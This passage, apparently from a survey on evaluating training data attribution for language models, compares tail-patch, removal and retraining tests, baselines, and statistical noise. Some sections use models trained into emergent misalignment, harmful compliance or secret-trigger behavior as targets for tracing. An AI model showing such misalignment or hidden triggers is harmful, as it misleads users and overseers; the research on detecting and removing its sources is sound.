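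The prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", covered 5,415 facts. For each of a prompt's ten top-ranked documents, Chang and colleagues started from the final checkpoint and took one training step on that document alone, using the pretraining settings. They recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer and averaged it over the ten documents.

They ranked the texts in two collections: 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and the 365 million web passages in the model's training data. The table gives the average change in probability.

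| Documents chosen by | Wikipedia sentences | Model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +2.11% |
| Gradient cosine without the curvature adjustment | +0.71% | +1.95% |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.83% |
| Embedding similarity | +0.31% | +0.54% |
| Known to state the fact | +0.52% | n/a |

TrackStar's documents raised the probability more than twice as much as BM25's, and more than sentences that state the fact did. The order within the top ten was also informative, since for Wikipedia sentences the top document alone raised the probability by 1.90%, about twice the average for all ten.

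Chang and colleagues did not report results for random documents, but they tested an older gradient method, TRAK, which almost never found a sentence stating the fact in this setting. A step on its documents lowered the probability by 0.02%, which suggests that a step on an unrelated sentence has almost no effect on average.

The test favors gradient-based methods because a gradient dot product estimates the effect of one training step, but these methods can still do poorly. On the model's training data, dot products that were not divided by gradient length achieved only +0.04%, partly because they often selected long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

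In *LoRIF*, a paper on storing gradients more compactly, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) checked whether tail-patch results agree with retraining. They retrained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on random halves of its training data. Gradient-based methods that better predicted the retrained models' losses also tended to do better on the tail-patch test. The method furthest from this trend uses no gradients and ranks documents by the similarity of their activations. The tail-patch test is therefore more reliable for comparing gradient-based methods with one another than for showing that they beat text similarity.

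Li and colleagues also ran a removal test on the same model, with ten test passages and three runs per condition. Deleting the top-ranked 1% of the training data for a passage raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, by 2.9. Deleting the bottom-ranked 1% lowered it by 0.7, even though the model trained for fewer updates. Both changes were in the direction the ranking predicted.

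Later versions of the tail-patch test differ in ways that affect the results. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version that puts all the top-ranked documents into one batch, takes a single training step and measures the change in log-probability. This measure gives more weight to changes in unlikely answers, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%, although the second is 400 times larger in absolute terms.

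Li and colleagues used the single-batch version on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. They could not reproduce the original training settings, which involved very large batches spread over thousands of GPUs, so they chose a learning rate that changed the model noticeably without ruining it. The size of the score depends on the learning rate, so it is only meaningful for comparing methods on the same model with the same step. *STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the change in log-probability that random documents cause, as a control.

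### Comparing one step with retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran both a one-step test and a removal test. Their method, DABGO, starts from a text that the model has generated and makes two altered copies of the model. Ten gradient steps make the text more likely under one copy, with weights θ₋, and ten steps in the other direction make it less likely under the other, with weights θ₊. The score of a training passage z is the difference between its losses under the two copies:

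score(z) = | L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊) |

The method relies on influence being roughly symmetric. If training on the generated text changes the loss on a passage, training on the passage should also change the loss on the generated text. For small steps, this follows from the influence formula, because swapping the two gradients doesn't change their curvature-weighted dot product.

Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. In the one-step test, they put the top-ranked passages into one batch, took one training step from the finished model and measured how much the likelihood of the generated text changed. The table gives the average absolute change as a percentage of the original likelihood.

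| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Embedding similarity | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

DABGO had the largest effect with 20 passages, but BM25 or embedding similarity did better with a single passage. TrackStar was only slightly better than random choice on Wikipedia, although it had clearly beaten BM25 in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models and longer target texts than Chang and colleagues, and a version of TrackStar without the prompt-specific adjustment. A method that does well on short factual answers may therefore do badly on other kinds of text.

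The percentages are large partly because a text's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 100-token text becomes 1% more likely, the whole text becomes about 170% more likely. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the change, so passages that make the text much less likely can score as high as passages that make it more likely. The likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%, so DABGO's average of 470.7% must include some large rises, but its 76.7% on Wikipedia could come from rises, falls or both.

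For the removal test, Berdoz and colleagues used four texts generated by the model trained on books. They deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each text, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained the model from scratch with the same settings. Deleting the passages chosen by DABGO consistently led to a higher loss on the text than deleting those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or embedding similarity.

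The experiment did not include random deletion as a comparison, so it ranks the methods but does not show how much of the loss comes from deleting the right passages. The training passages also overlap. Each is 256 tokens long and starts 128 tokens after the previous one, so deleting a single passage leaves most of its text in its neighbors. A method that ranks neighboring passages together therefore has an advantage in this test.

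DABGO does best of the four methods in both the one-step test and the removal test when selecting 20 passages from the books. This is weak evidence that one step can replace retraining, because two unrelated tests of four methods would have the same top method a quarter of the time.

Neither test measures a behavior rate. If a text has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, making it six times more likely has no practical effect on what the model writes. Even if experimenters sampled and graded answers after the single step, it might change too few of them to detect. In Paulo and colleagues' evaluation of 440 answers, for example, a rise of 0.9 percentage points would be about four answers. Testing the effect on a behavior rate therefore usually takes a longer training run.

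## Comparison with random, text-similarity and content-based selection

Removal and fine-tuning tests compare the top-ranked documents with other selections of the same size, and the meaning of a good result depends on the comparison. If a ranking beats random selection, its top documents probably matter for the behavior, but a keyword search might have found them too.

### What each comparison rules out

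| Comparison selection | Explanation ruled out if the top-ranked documents have a larger effect |
|---|---|
| Random documents | Any loss of data, or any drop in the number of updates, has this effect |
| Random documents matched on length and word frequency | Any documents of this length and vocabulary have this effect |
| BM25 | Any documents that share words with the prompts or example answers have this effect |
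| Embedding similarity | Any documents on the same topic or in the same style have this effect |
| Judge or safety classifier | Any documents that visibly show the behavior have this effect |

Experimenters need a random selection even when they include stronger comparisons, because a text-similarity method may itself fail. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on web text with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, in which choosing pretraining documents by embedding similarity did not beat choosing them at random. In such a setting, beating embedding similarity is only weak evidence that an attribution method works.

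Matching the control documents to the top-ranked ones can hide part of a real effect. If most of the long answers in a training set are flattering, deleting a random set of long answers will also reduce flattery. Even a correct ranking will then have a smaller advantage over the matched control than over an unmatched one. Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments avoided this problem by matching on sentence length and word frequency, which have little to do with whether a reflexive pronoun agrees with its subject.

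When an attribution method ties with embedding similarity, its top-ranked documents may well cause the behavior, but estimating their training effects did not improve the selection. The two methods may also have chosen different documents with similar effects, so it helps to report how many documents the selections share. Rankings from different families of methods usually differ a lot. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same family, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 65% were those of a word-overlap method and an embedding method.

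A judge or classifier is hard to beat when someone wrote the documents to be bad, as in most emergent misalignment datasets, but it is useless for subliminal learning, where the documents contain only numbers. An attribution ranking that ties with a judge on harmful advice might still be valuable for behaviors with less obvious sources, but the tie provides no evidence of this.

### Building an embedding-similarity ranking

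An embedding-similarity ranking usually starts from several example answers, so each training document has several cosines, which experimenters have to combine into one score.

Embedding only the prompts finds documents on the same subjects, whether or not their answers show the behavior, so for a behavior such as flattery the examples should include the answers. Even then, the vector for a flattering comment on a poem may mostly reflect that the comment is about a poem. Averaging a document's cosine similarity to examples on many subjects reduces this problem. Taking the maximum instead favors documents that closely resemble any single example.

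Suppose one example answer is about health and has the vector (1, 0), and another is about money and has the vector (0, 1). A training document purely about health, also (1, 0), has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the two examples and a maximum of 1. A document that combines features of both examples, with the vector (0.71, 0.71), has an average and a maximum of 0.71. Averaging therefore ranks the mixed document first, while the maximum ranks the health document first. Averaging suits a behavior with a common style across subjects, and the maximum suits one that takes several unrelated forms.

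Experimenters can also subtract the vectors of ordinary answers to the same prompts, so that the result reflects the behavior more than the subject. But a subtraction that helps one method can make another much worse, so a fair test uses the form that suits each method. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's score for an incorrect statement from its score for the correct one, and they did the same with BM25. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as high as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did substantially better when they ranked by the correct statement alone.

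The vectors can come from a separate embedding model or from the hidden states of the model under study. Common choices are the final layer's state at the last token, which is computed from the whole text, and an average over all the tokens. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out that averaging makes a harmful text's representation noisy, because the text also contains many neutral words. The paper therefore denoises the vectors of both the training documents and the examples.

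The trained model's hidden states are a weaker control for text similarity than a separate embedding model, because training has already shaped them. If a ranking fails to beat hidden-state similarity, gradients may be unnecessary, but information from inside the trained model may still be useful. Testing whether the text alone is enough to select the documents requires an embedding model independent of the training run.

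### An early result against influence functions

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared hidden-state similarity with three gradient-based methods and concluded that influence functions consistently perform poorly in most settings. In one experiment, they fine-tuned chat models on a mixture of 20 harmful answers and 230 harmless ones. The harmful answers mattered, since the mixture raised Llama 2's rate of compliance with harmful requests to about 90%, while harmless data alone left it below 1%.

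For Llama 2, hidden-state similarity traced harmful answers back to harmful training examples 97.7% of the time, while the gradient methods did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time. The gap was also large in matching answers to training examples with the same emotion or secret trigger phrase.

One of their examples suggests a reason. The model's answer about insider trading was a numbered list of steps, and one gradient method traced it to a harmless list of ways to recycle paper. The measurement function was the loss on the whole answer, much of which was ordinary business language in an ordinary format. The recycling list may really have made this text more probable without making the model more willing to help with crimes.

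Besides comparing rankings with labels, Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples that each method chose and measured their accuracy. Hidden-state similarity led to higher accuracy on recognizing emotions and transforming sentences, while all methods did about equally well on simple mathematics. The negative result is therefore based on more than labels, but the fine-tuning test measured task accuracy, not the rate of harmful answers.

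They offer three explanations. The first is approximation error. Researchers add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and this constant can dominate so much that the curvature correction nearly disappears. The second is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The third is that changes in weights do not track changes in behavior, since fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the weights equally far. This last argument is weak because the influence formula multiplies the change in weights by the behavior gradient, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

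### The DATE-LM benchmark

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares attribution methods with simpler baselines on three tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts. The gradient-based methods include gradient dot products, gradient cosine similarity, LESS, EK-FAC and DataInf, a faster approximation of influence functions. The baselines include BM25, hidden-state similarity and, for toxicity, several safety classifiers.

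On the first task, the simple methods other than random selection did as well as gradients or better. The experimenters trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 200 more steps on 100,000 passages selected from a million web passages. Starting from the later of two checkpoints, random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.8% on seven benchmarks. BM25, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine all gave about 50.3%, and a classifier that grades a text's educational value gave 50.6%. Changing the training seed changed a method's average by less than 0.1 points.

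The results for instruction tuning were less clear. Three random selections of 10,000 examples gave scores of 59.4%, 60.2% and 60.9% on the MMLU exam. Selecting by gradient cosine gave 58.4%, below all three, and selecting by a weighted average of hidden states gave 62.4%. With only one random selection, a method's margin over random could have differed by up to 1.5 points by chance.

For the toxicity task, they hid fewer than 100 harmful answers among 10,000 harmless conversations. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A ranking that places every harmful answer above every harmless conversation scores 1, and a random order scores below 0.01 on average. The score for hidden-state similarity depended heavily on which model supplied the hidden states. On examples from the ToxicChat dataset, it was 0.37 with Pythia-1B, 0.63 with Llama 3.2 1B and 0.99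 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Gradient methods depended just as heavily on the example answers. With Pythia-1B and the JailbreakBench dataset, LESS scored 1.000 using the dataset's labelled harmful answers as examples, but 0.002 using harmful answers that the model had generated itself. A negative result like that of Li, Zhao and colleagues may therefore reflect the choice of example answers as much as the method.

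A harder version of the task adds about 100 refusals of harmful requests to the training data. The refusals resemble the harmful examples in subject and style but teach the opposite behavior. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUPRC over three datasets fell from 0.99 to 0.59 for hidden-state similarity and from 0.63 to 0.37 for LESS, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 for WildGuard, a safety classifier. Deleting a refusal by mistake is worse than deleting a random conversation because it could make the retrained model less safe.

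For the fact-tracing task, Jiao and colleagues taught models false facts. They chose 20 entities, such as Microsoft, and replaced the answer with a wrong one, such as Google, in half of the training questions about each. They collected the held-out questions to which the trained model gave the false answer in all five samples. They then deleted the ten top-ranked examples per entity, retrained the model and measured how often it still gave the false answers. The second column of the table gives the share of supporting training examples that each method ranked in its top 50.

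| Examples chosen by | In top 50, Llama 8B | False answers after removal, Pythia 1B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 62.5% | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 22.6% | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 62.6% | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | n/a | 15.5% | 19.4% | n/a |
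| EK-FAC | n/a | 15.5% | 14.8% | n/a |

Gradient cosine did better than BM25 and hidden-state similarity on all three models, though only barely on Pythia. On Llama 8B, it found about as many supporting examples as hidden-state similarity, but deleting the examples it selected nearly eliminated the false answers.

The table has no row for random removal, which makes the size of the effects hard to judge. Each method removed at most 200 examples, ten for each of 20 entities. That is about a sixth of the false examples in the training set, yet the rate fell by at least two thirds for every method. Some of this drop may be unrelated to the removed examples. The rate before removal was 100% because the experimenters kept only questions that the model always got wrong in the intended way, and a model retrained on the same data would probably give some different answers, as Nadkarni and colleagues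 found when they repeated stretches of pretraining. The averages are also over five rounds of sampling, not five training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Finding bad documents and changing the rate

Precision (the share of selected documents labeled "bad"), AUPRC and other measures of agreement with labels require no retraining. They are imperfect substitutes for a removal test because some bad documents affect the behavior more than others, some are redundant, and documents without the label can also contribute.

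Jiao and colleagues also retrained models after deleting the 30 examples that each filter ranked most toxic. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B without the added refusals. The harm rate is the share of answers that a judge rated as fully complying with a harmful request.

| Training data | AUPRC, ToxicChat | Harm rate, ToxicChat | AUPRC, JailbreakBench | Harm rate, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
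| Everything | n/a | 40.7% | n/a | 60.0% |
| Filtered by hidden-state similarity | 0.99 | 29.3% | 0.98 | 74.0% |
| Filtered by WildGuard | 0.56 | 27.3% | 0.99 | 58.7% |
| Filtered by LESS | 0.50 | 22.7% | 0.77 | 55.3% |
| Harmless conversations only | n/a | 32.0% | n/a | 56.0% |

LESS was the worst of the three methods at finding the labelled examples, but filtering with it led to the lowest harm rate on both datasets. Hidden-state similarity had an AUPRC of at least 0.98, so nearly all of the 30 examples it chose must have been harmful, and LESS cannot have removed many more. LESS may have chosen the harmful examples with the largest effects, or the difference may be due to chance. Chance probably plays a part, because removing 30 of the 97 ToxicChat examples led to a lower harm rate than removing all 97.

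Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, report an even sharper contrast. They mixed harmful answers and refusals into about 41,600 harmless conversations, then deleted the 100 examples each method ranked highest and retrained. On the XSTest dataset, the safety classifier Llama Guard and their own method, which ranks examples by gradient cosine similarity, each had 57 harmful examples in the top 100. With no filtering, Llama 3 8B complied with 50% of the harmful test requests. Deleting Llama Guard's top 100 left that rate unchanged, while deleting the gradient method's top 100 reduced it to 5%.

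Since precision and recall were identical, the difference must come from which harmful examples the filters deleted, from the other 43 examples, or from chance. For example, Llama Guard could have deleted refusals, which would cancel some of the benefit. The test had only 20 prompts, so the two rates correspond to ten harmful answers and one harmful answer.

The same paper includes one of the few retraining tests with a general-purpose text embedder as the control. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies and trained models to predict each person's occupation. They measured bias as the gap between the models' accuracy on male and female physicians.

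| Deleted examples | Biased examples among the 100, Llama 3 8B | Gap, Llama 3 8B | Gap, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Chosen by text embeddings | 50 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Chosen by gradient cosine | 61 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Deleting a set in which half the examples were biased made one model more biased and the other less biased. Pan and colleagues suggest that the embedder also removed unbiased examples that the model needed to learn the task. They did not delete random examples for comparison, so removing any 100 examples might change the gap by as much.

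A bigger drop after removal is not always evidence of a better ranking. On another set of facts, Jiao and colleagues found that BM25 put 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS put 4% there. Yet Llama 3.1 8B answered only 29% of questions correctly after LESS's top ten examples were deleted, compared with 39% after BM25's were. They conclude that LESS identified examples that influence the model without stating the fact. Another possibility is that LESS's top ten taught the model how to answer this kind of question at all. A random control and a test on unrelated facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

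### What similarity leaves out

Two years after their negative result, three of the same researchers returned to the question with a colleague. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that hidden-state similarity and gradient scores have a common structure. For a single step of training, the estimated effect of document z on a behavior measured at prompt q is proportional to

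−(behavior signal at q) × (similarity of q and z) × (training signal from z)

The similarity term compares how the model's outputs on q and on z depend on its weights. The behavior signal is the direction in which the output on q must move for the model to show more of the behavior. The training signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on z, so it depends on the answer in the training document and is close to zero if the model already gives that answer. Similarity between hidden states leaves out both signals, which is equivalent to assuming that every document pushes the model's output in the same direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that adding the two signals back closes much of the gap between the two kinds of method.

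This explains why similarity methods confuse refusals with harmful answers. The requests look alike, but the training signals point in different directions. Gradient methods take the training signal into account, so in principle they should tell the two apart. They did not do so reliably in *DATE-LM*'s harder toxicity task, and with Llama 3.1 8B they scored below hidden-state similarity.

The 2026 paper also revises the earlier explanation of why methods disagree. The researchers trained a simple classifier on small images of clothing, for which they could compute the effects of interventions almost exactly. Changing the behavior measure from the loss to a raw output score changed the ranking computed this way. The ranking for one training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking for fully re-optimizing the model. Two rankings can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because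 they predict the results of different experiments. A removal test can show which ranking better predicts the effect of removal, but one that fails the test might still predict the effect of one more training step.

### Equal size and equal cost

For a fair comparison, each method should select the same amount of data. Safety classifiers normally output a yes-or-no label, so Pan et al. and Jiao et al. ranked documents by each classifier's confidence that they were unsafe and selected as many top-ranked documents as they did for the other methods. When experimenters delete the top ten documents for each of many prompts, a method whose lists overlap less deletes more distinct documents in total.

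The comparison can also depend on whether experimenters delete the most helpful or the most harmful examples. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) removed equal shares of the data, selected by influence functions, by gradient similarity or at random, then retrained a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. The paper reports that deleting the 30% of examples ranked most helpful by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the 30% ranked most helpful by influence functions left it at about 56%. But gradient similarity did only about as well as random choice at finding examples that harm the reward model.

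Any extra steps should also be handled equally across methods. In the pretraining task of *DATE-LM*, all ranking methods added random noise to their scores to make the selection more diverse. With too much or too little noise, a method that otherwise beat random selection could do worse than it. Jiao and colleagues tuned the noise level for each method and suggest that an earlier comparison may have underrated gradient cosine by not doing so.

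Comparing methods at equal resource use is a separate requirement. It matters when the purpose is to build a better training set, because the compute used for scoring could have gone elsewhere. If the question is which documents caused a behavior, the ranking that best predicts the effects of removal is preferable, even if it takes more compute. Matlin and colleagues propose counting all resources, including those used for scoring, trial runs and human inspection, and giving the simpler methods the same total to use for more training data or more experiments.

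Counting the compute used for selection could change the results considerably. In the pretraining task of *DATE-LM*, selection by gradient cosine took about 10 hours on eight GPUs and training took 1.5 hours, so random selection with the same total compute could have trained for more than seven times as long. On the toxicity task, EK-FAC scoring for Llama 3.2 1B took 12 GPU-hours, about three times as long as training a model of that size. The methods also differ in how much storage they need. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) notes that a full gradient is as large as the model and that influence functions can require storing one for every document, while an embedding has a small fixed size.

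Methods based on activations are much faster than influence functions. In a timing test by Kowal and colleagues on 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, while a probe that scores each document directly took 57. Subtracting the activations of the model's own answer raised the probe's time to 142 seconds, because the model first had to generate an answer to every prompt.

GPU-hours do not account for human labor. To obtain example answers for their gradient ranking, Pan and colleagues ran Llama Guard over the whole training set, then had people check the flagged examples, fewer than 200 in each experiment. A comparison at equal effort would also apply these human checks to Llama Guard's selection, for example by keeping in the training set any flagged document that the checkers judged harmless.

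## Separating a real shift in the rate from noise

When Paulo and colleagues deleted the top-ranked fifth of their bad career advice, the misalignment rate fell from about 45% to about 40%. But two models can differ by five points even when trained on the same data. The drop supports the ranking only if it is large compared with the variation unrelated to the deletion.

### Where the variation comes from

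The first source of noise is the sampling of answers. A model with a true rate of 45% gives 198 misaligned answers out of 440 on average, but one sample might contain 185 and the next 210.

The second is the choice of prompts, which stand in for a much wider range of questions. Paulo and colleagues' 44 prompts include two about scuba diving without training, two about making money quickly and two from someone who fears she is pregnant and whose partner has left, so they cover fewer than 44 distinct situations.

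The third is the judge. Paulo and colleagues removed some of its randomness by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of sampling a single grade. They also deleted a sentence in the judge's instructions that expressed worry about the model being harmful, and the scores barely changed. But the judge can still make consistent errors. Suppose it flags 90% of misaligned answers and 5% of harmless ones. A true drop from 45% to 40% then appears as a drop of 4.25 points, so the errors only shrink the measured effect. But if deleting documents makes the bad answers subtler, and the judge now flags only 80% of them, an unchanged true rate of 45% appears to fall from 43.3% to 38.8%. Hand-grading some answers from each condition, without knowing which model wrote them, can help check for this.

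The last source of noise is the training run. Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments show this noise clearly because they use no sampled answers or judge. Across the five reference models, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.5 points for determiners and nouns, but 8.7 points for reflexives at the front of a sentence.

| Source of variation | More answers per prompt | More prompts | More training runs |
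|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Choice of prompts | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Random judge errors | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Consistent judge errors | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training runs | No effect | Helps partly | Helps |

Adding prompts reduces only some of the variation between runs. Differences that affect only a few prompts average out, but a run that is worse on every prompt stays worse however many prompts the experimenters add.

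### How many runs a test needs

If n answers are independent and the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/440) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The standard error of a difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, or about 3.4 points. A five-point drop is about 1.5 standard errors. Two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about one time in seven, so a drop of that size in one pair of runs is weak evidence. With 12 runs per condition, the number Paulo and colleagues used, each rate is based on 5,280 answers, and the sampling error of the difference falls to about 1 point.

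That figure is too optimistic because the answers are not independent. In an extreme case, 20 of the 44 prompts always draw a misaligned answer and the other 24 never do. Sampling ten answers per prompt then gives no more information than sampling one, and the standard error for prompts of this kind is 7.5 points instead of 2.4. Asking both models the same prompts removes much of this problem, since a prompt that draws misaligned answers does so from both. The remaining problem is that deleting the documents may change the answers to some prompts more than others.

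For K prompts, m answers per prompt and R runs per condition, the variance of the difference is roughly

2w/(K × m × R) + 2s²/R + τ²/K

The first term is the sampling error, where w, the variance of a single answer, is at most p(1 − p). In the second term, s is the standard deviation of the true rate across runs. In the third, τ is the standard deviation of the deletion's effect across prompts. Additional runs do not reduce the third term.

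The table uses assumed values of 3 points for s and 10 points for τ. The last column gives the effect, equal to 2.8 standard errors, that a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect 80% of the time.

| Design, per condition | Error from sampled answers | Adding variation between runs | Adding choice of prompts | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 44 prompts, 10 answers each | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
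| 1 run, 44 prompts, 100 answers each | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 13.0 |
| 12 runs, 44 prompts, 10 answers each | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 12 runs, 176 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

Sampling ten times as many answers from a single pair of models barely helps. Under the same assumptions, detecting a five-point effect takes 32 runs per condition with 44 prompts, but only 8 with 176 prompts. Training a model usually takes far more compute than sampling answers from it, so writing more prompts is often better than training more models. Experimenters still need several runs per condition, because a single run gives no estimate of s.

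The ranking also varies between training runs. Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores from different training runs of the same model, and the scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Retraining twelve times after deleting one fixed set of documents tests that set, but scores from another run might have selected a somewhat different one. Dai and colleagues computed a separate ranking from each reference model, so their results include this variation. A random control has the same problem if every run deletes the same random set. Drawing a new set for each run avoids it.

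### Pairing the runs

Pairing runs by initial weights and data order, as Epifano did, can reduce run-to-run variation if the analysis uses the difference within each pair. An initialization that tends to produce a high misalignment rate raises both rates in the pair, so its effect cancels in the subtraction. If the rates in each condition have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. This falls to 1.9 points if the paired rates have a correlation of 0.8.

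Pairing helps only if the paired runs stay similar, and they may not. In Dai and colleagues' results for "ever" after "only", the paired differences had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with the 8.1 expected for unrelated runs given the spread in each condition. But across their 15 phenomena, pairing reduced the spread in about half and increased it in the rest. Estimates of spread from five models are rough, but these show no sign of a general benefit. One likely reason is that the models were trained from scratch for many epochs, which gave small early differences time to grow. Short fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model may stay closer.

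Li and colleagues, who developed the LoRIF attribution method, used a stricter form of pairing for single-document removals. They removed the document from its batch, leaving seven examples instead of eight, and kept every later batch unchanged. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and made the GPU calculations deterministic.

### The sign-flip test

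Paired runs allow an exact test. If deleting the top-ranked documents has the same effect as deleting random ones, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst calculates the mean difference for every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as large as the observed mean.

Suppose five pairs show extra drops of 6, 4, 7, 3 and −1 points. Of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs, only the observed one and the all-positive one give a mean at least as large as the observed mean, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. If all five drops had been positive, it would have been 1/32, or about 0.03, the smallest value that five pairs can give. A two-sided test also counts equally large differences in the other direction, so its p-value could not be below 1/16.

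Dai and colleagues obtained a p-value of 1/32 with five models. They averaged each model's extra loss over all 15 phenomena, so the result supports the method as a whole but does not test each phenomenon separately. All five models also read the data in the same order, so the test does not cover variation from data order.

The number of independent pairs can be smaller than the number of runs. Twelve runs that combine four initializations with three data orders may form four groups of similar runs, one for each initialization. It is then safer to flip the signs of the differences in each group together, but the p-value can't be smaller than 1/16.

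### Testing many behaviors at once

An experiment with eight behaviors, five selection methods and three removal sizes has 120 comparisons. If none of the deletions has any effect, about six comparisons will pass a 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0004 here. A sign-flip test on five pairs of runs can't reach that threshold, however large the effect. At least 12 pairs are needed, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,096.

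A less strict correction flips the signs of all the differences from one pair of runs together, and records the largest mean difference for each combination of flips across pairs. An observed effect counts if it exceeds the recorded value for at least 95% of the combinations. This accounts for many comparisons sharing the same trained models, but the effects need to be on a common scale. Experimenters can also name one main comparison in advance, or combine the outcomes into one average as Dai and colleagues did. Reporting only the removal size or checkpoint with the best result is still multiple testing.

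### Influence on a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence in a way that accounts for the randomness of training. It treats a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, from which each training run draws one model. A document's influence is the difference between the distributions of some measurement when models are trained with and without that document. This can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

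Comparing mean behavior rates can miss an important change. A mean misalignment rate of 45% could come from runs that are all near 45%, or from runs split evenly between rates near 10% and near 80%. Deleting documents might turn the first situation into the second without changing the mean. That would matter a great deal to a developer who trains only one model, because its rate could then be near either 10% or 80%.

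Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such cases in small networks. In a toy regression problem, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing another shifted it modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also removed random tenths of two datasets, measured the effects of each removal over 50 runs, and ranked the removals by their effect on the mean and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% on one dataset and 11% on the other, about as much as unrelated rankings would. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs is accurate only to within about 20%.

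The same framework explains why earlier attempts to predict the effect of removing one document often failed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it with single examples removed. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs, even without pairing. The effects were therefore real but much smaller than the variation between runs. The predictions came from differentiating through the whole training process, so this result does not show that influence functions that need less compute would do as well.

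Measuring a single document's effect on a behavior rate takes too many runs to be practical. If a thousand documents together lower a rate by 5 points and contribute equally, each lowers it by 0.005 points. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting one document's effect would take more than five million unpaired runs per condition. This is a good reason to test rankings by deleting groups of documents.

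Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without assuming that training has a single best solution. They prove that, if training settles at a local minimum and certain other conditions hold, differentiating through a long training run gives the influence-function estimate plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. On the concrete task, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training. Researchers can then approximate the distribution after a removal by training many models on the full data and shifting each by its own influence estimate. In the experiments, however, influence functions did not predict changes in variance well.

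### LoRIF's retraining experiments

Li and colleagues tested predictions about the effect of removing single documents from GPT-2 small's training data. They chose 50 of 1,024 training passages at random before computing any scores, so the test was not limited to top-ranked documents. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 more, each missing a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. They then averaged each removal's effect on the loss across the seeds for each of 487 test passages.

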